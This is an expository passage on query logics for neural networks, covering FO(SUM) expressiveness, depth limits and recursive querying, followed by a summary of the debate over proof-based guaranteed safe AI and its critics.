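means that the output is positive when the input is val. The sum runs over the hidden units x, w gives the weights and b the biases.

For networks of a known depth with a fixed number of inputs, FO(SUM) can express every black-box query that uses only linear arithmetic, even though it cannot quantify over all real inputs. With one input and one hidden layer, for example, the network's output is made of straight pieces that can meet only where a hidden unit switches on or off, at −b(x)/w(in, x). For ReLU(z) − 2 · ReLU(z − 1), these points are 0 and 1. To check that the output never exceeds 1 between 0 and 2, we only need to evaluate it at 0, 1 and 2, which gives 0, 1 and 0. With more inputs, the formulas divide the input space into cells instead of intervals. The number of cells grows too quickly with the number of inputs for this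 method to be practical for images.

White-box formulas can also express some properties of F that black-box formulas cannot, such as whether the integral of F from 0 to 1 is zero. If F has an upward spike at each number in one finite set and an equal downward spike at each number in another, the integral is zero exactly when the two sets are the same size. A black-box formula for this property could therefore be used to test whether two finite sets are the same size, which first-order logic cannot do.

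If the depth is unknown, FO(SUM) loses almost all its power over such properties. Suppose the truth of a formula depends only on the function that a network computes. The formula is then true of every network with a given number of inputs and outputs, or false of every one. The proof resembles a game in which Duplicator hides a difference far away:

1. Take any two networks, N₁ and N₂, and build a larger network with two long chains of units that pass values on unchanged. Only one chain affects the output.
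2. Put N₁ in the middle of that chain and N₂ in the middle of the other. The larger network computes the same function as N₁.
3. Swap N₁ and N₂. The larger network now computes the same function as N₂.
4. A formula of FO(SUM) can inspect only a bounded neighbourhood of each unit. If the chains are long enough, it cannot detect which of the small networks is connected to the output, so it has the same truth value before and after the swap.
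5. The formula must therefore have the same truth value for N₁ and N₂.

The language cannot express even the property "the output at 0 is 0", because evaluating a network takes as many nested sums as the network has layers.

*Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures* (Grohe, Standke and colleagues, 2026) adds loops to the query language. These are definitions that repeat until nothing changes, and they can evaluate a network of any depth. Queries in a restricted version of the language, without multiplication inside loops, can always be evaluated in polynomial time. However, deciding whether a network ever gives a non-zero output is NP-complete, even with a single input, so the restricted version cannot express this query unless P equals NP. Depth makes the single-input case hard. For example, the function 2 · ReLU(x) − 4 · ReLU(x − 1/2) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back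 to 0 between x = 0 and x = 1. Applying it 50 times in a row takes only 100 hidden units but gives 2^50 straight pieces.

### The debate on guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose basing the safety of advanced AI on proofs. Their plan has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a bound on the probability of harm. Their main argument is that tests cover only the situations testers tried, which is too little when a single failure could be catastrophic.

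In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) disputes that such proofs can cover the threats that matter most. Dickson argues that a proof concerns symbols, and that its conclusion holds in the physical world only as far as its model of that world is accurate. To prove that a new piece of DNA is harmless, we would need a model of the human body that predicts the DNA's effects, and precise data about the body's initial state. Neither exists, and Dickson doubts that AI will supply them soon enough to help. A guarantee about a machine would also require continued physical inspection, because someone could alter the machine after the proof.

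Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) answers this objection and similar ones. Defenders of the plan hold that a model needs to be accurate only for a particular use, and they don't claim certainty about the world, since the model can allow for unknowns by assuming a wide range of outcomes. Engineers already certify bridges and aircraft with imperfect models. Verifying the most capable network itself may also be unnecessary. The network could propose a plan or program, which a small, trusted checker would accept only with a valid proof.

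This last idea avoids much of the difficulty of verifying large networks, because the proof is about the proposal, not the weights that produced it. It doesn't resolve Dickson's point about biology, since a proof about a proposed molecule still needs a model of the body. The idea is a stronger reply for software, where the thing to be modelled is often a programming language with exact rules.

The 2026 competition offers some evidence on whether AI can reduce the effort of verification. Two researchers built Vibecheck, the second-place tool, using the coding agent Claude Code for two months. It solved 3,108 tasks, 56 fewer than the winner, with no recorded errors. This supports the view that AI can quickly produce good verifiers. But the competition supplied the formal requirements, and Dickson's objection is about how to obtain requirements and models that match the physical world.
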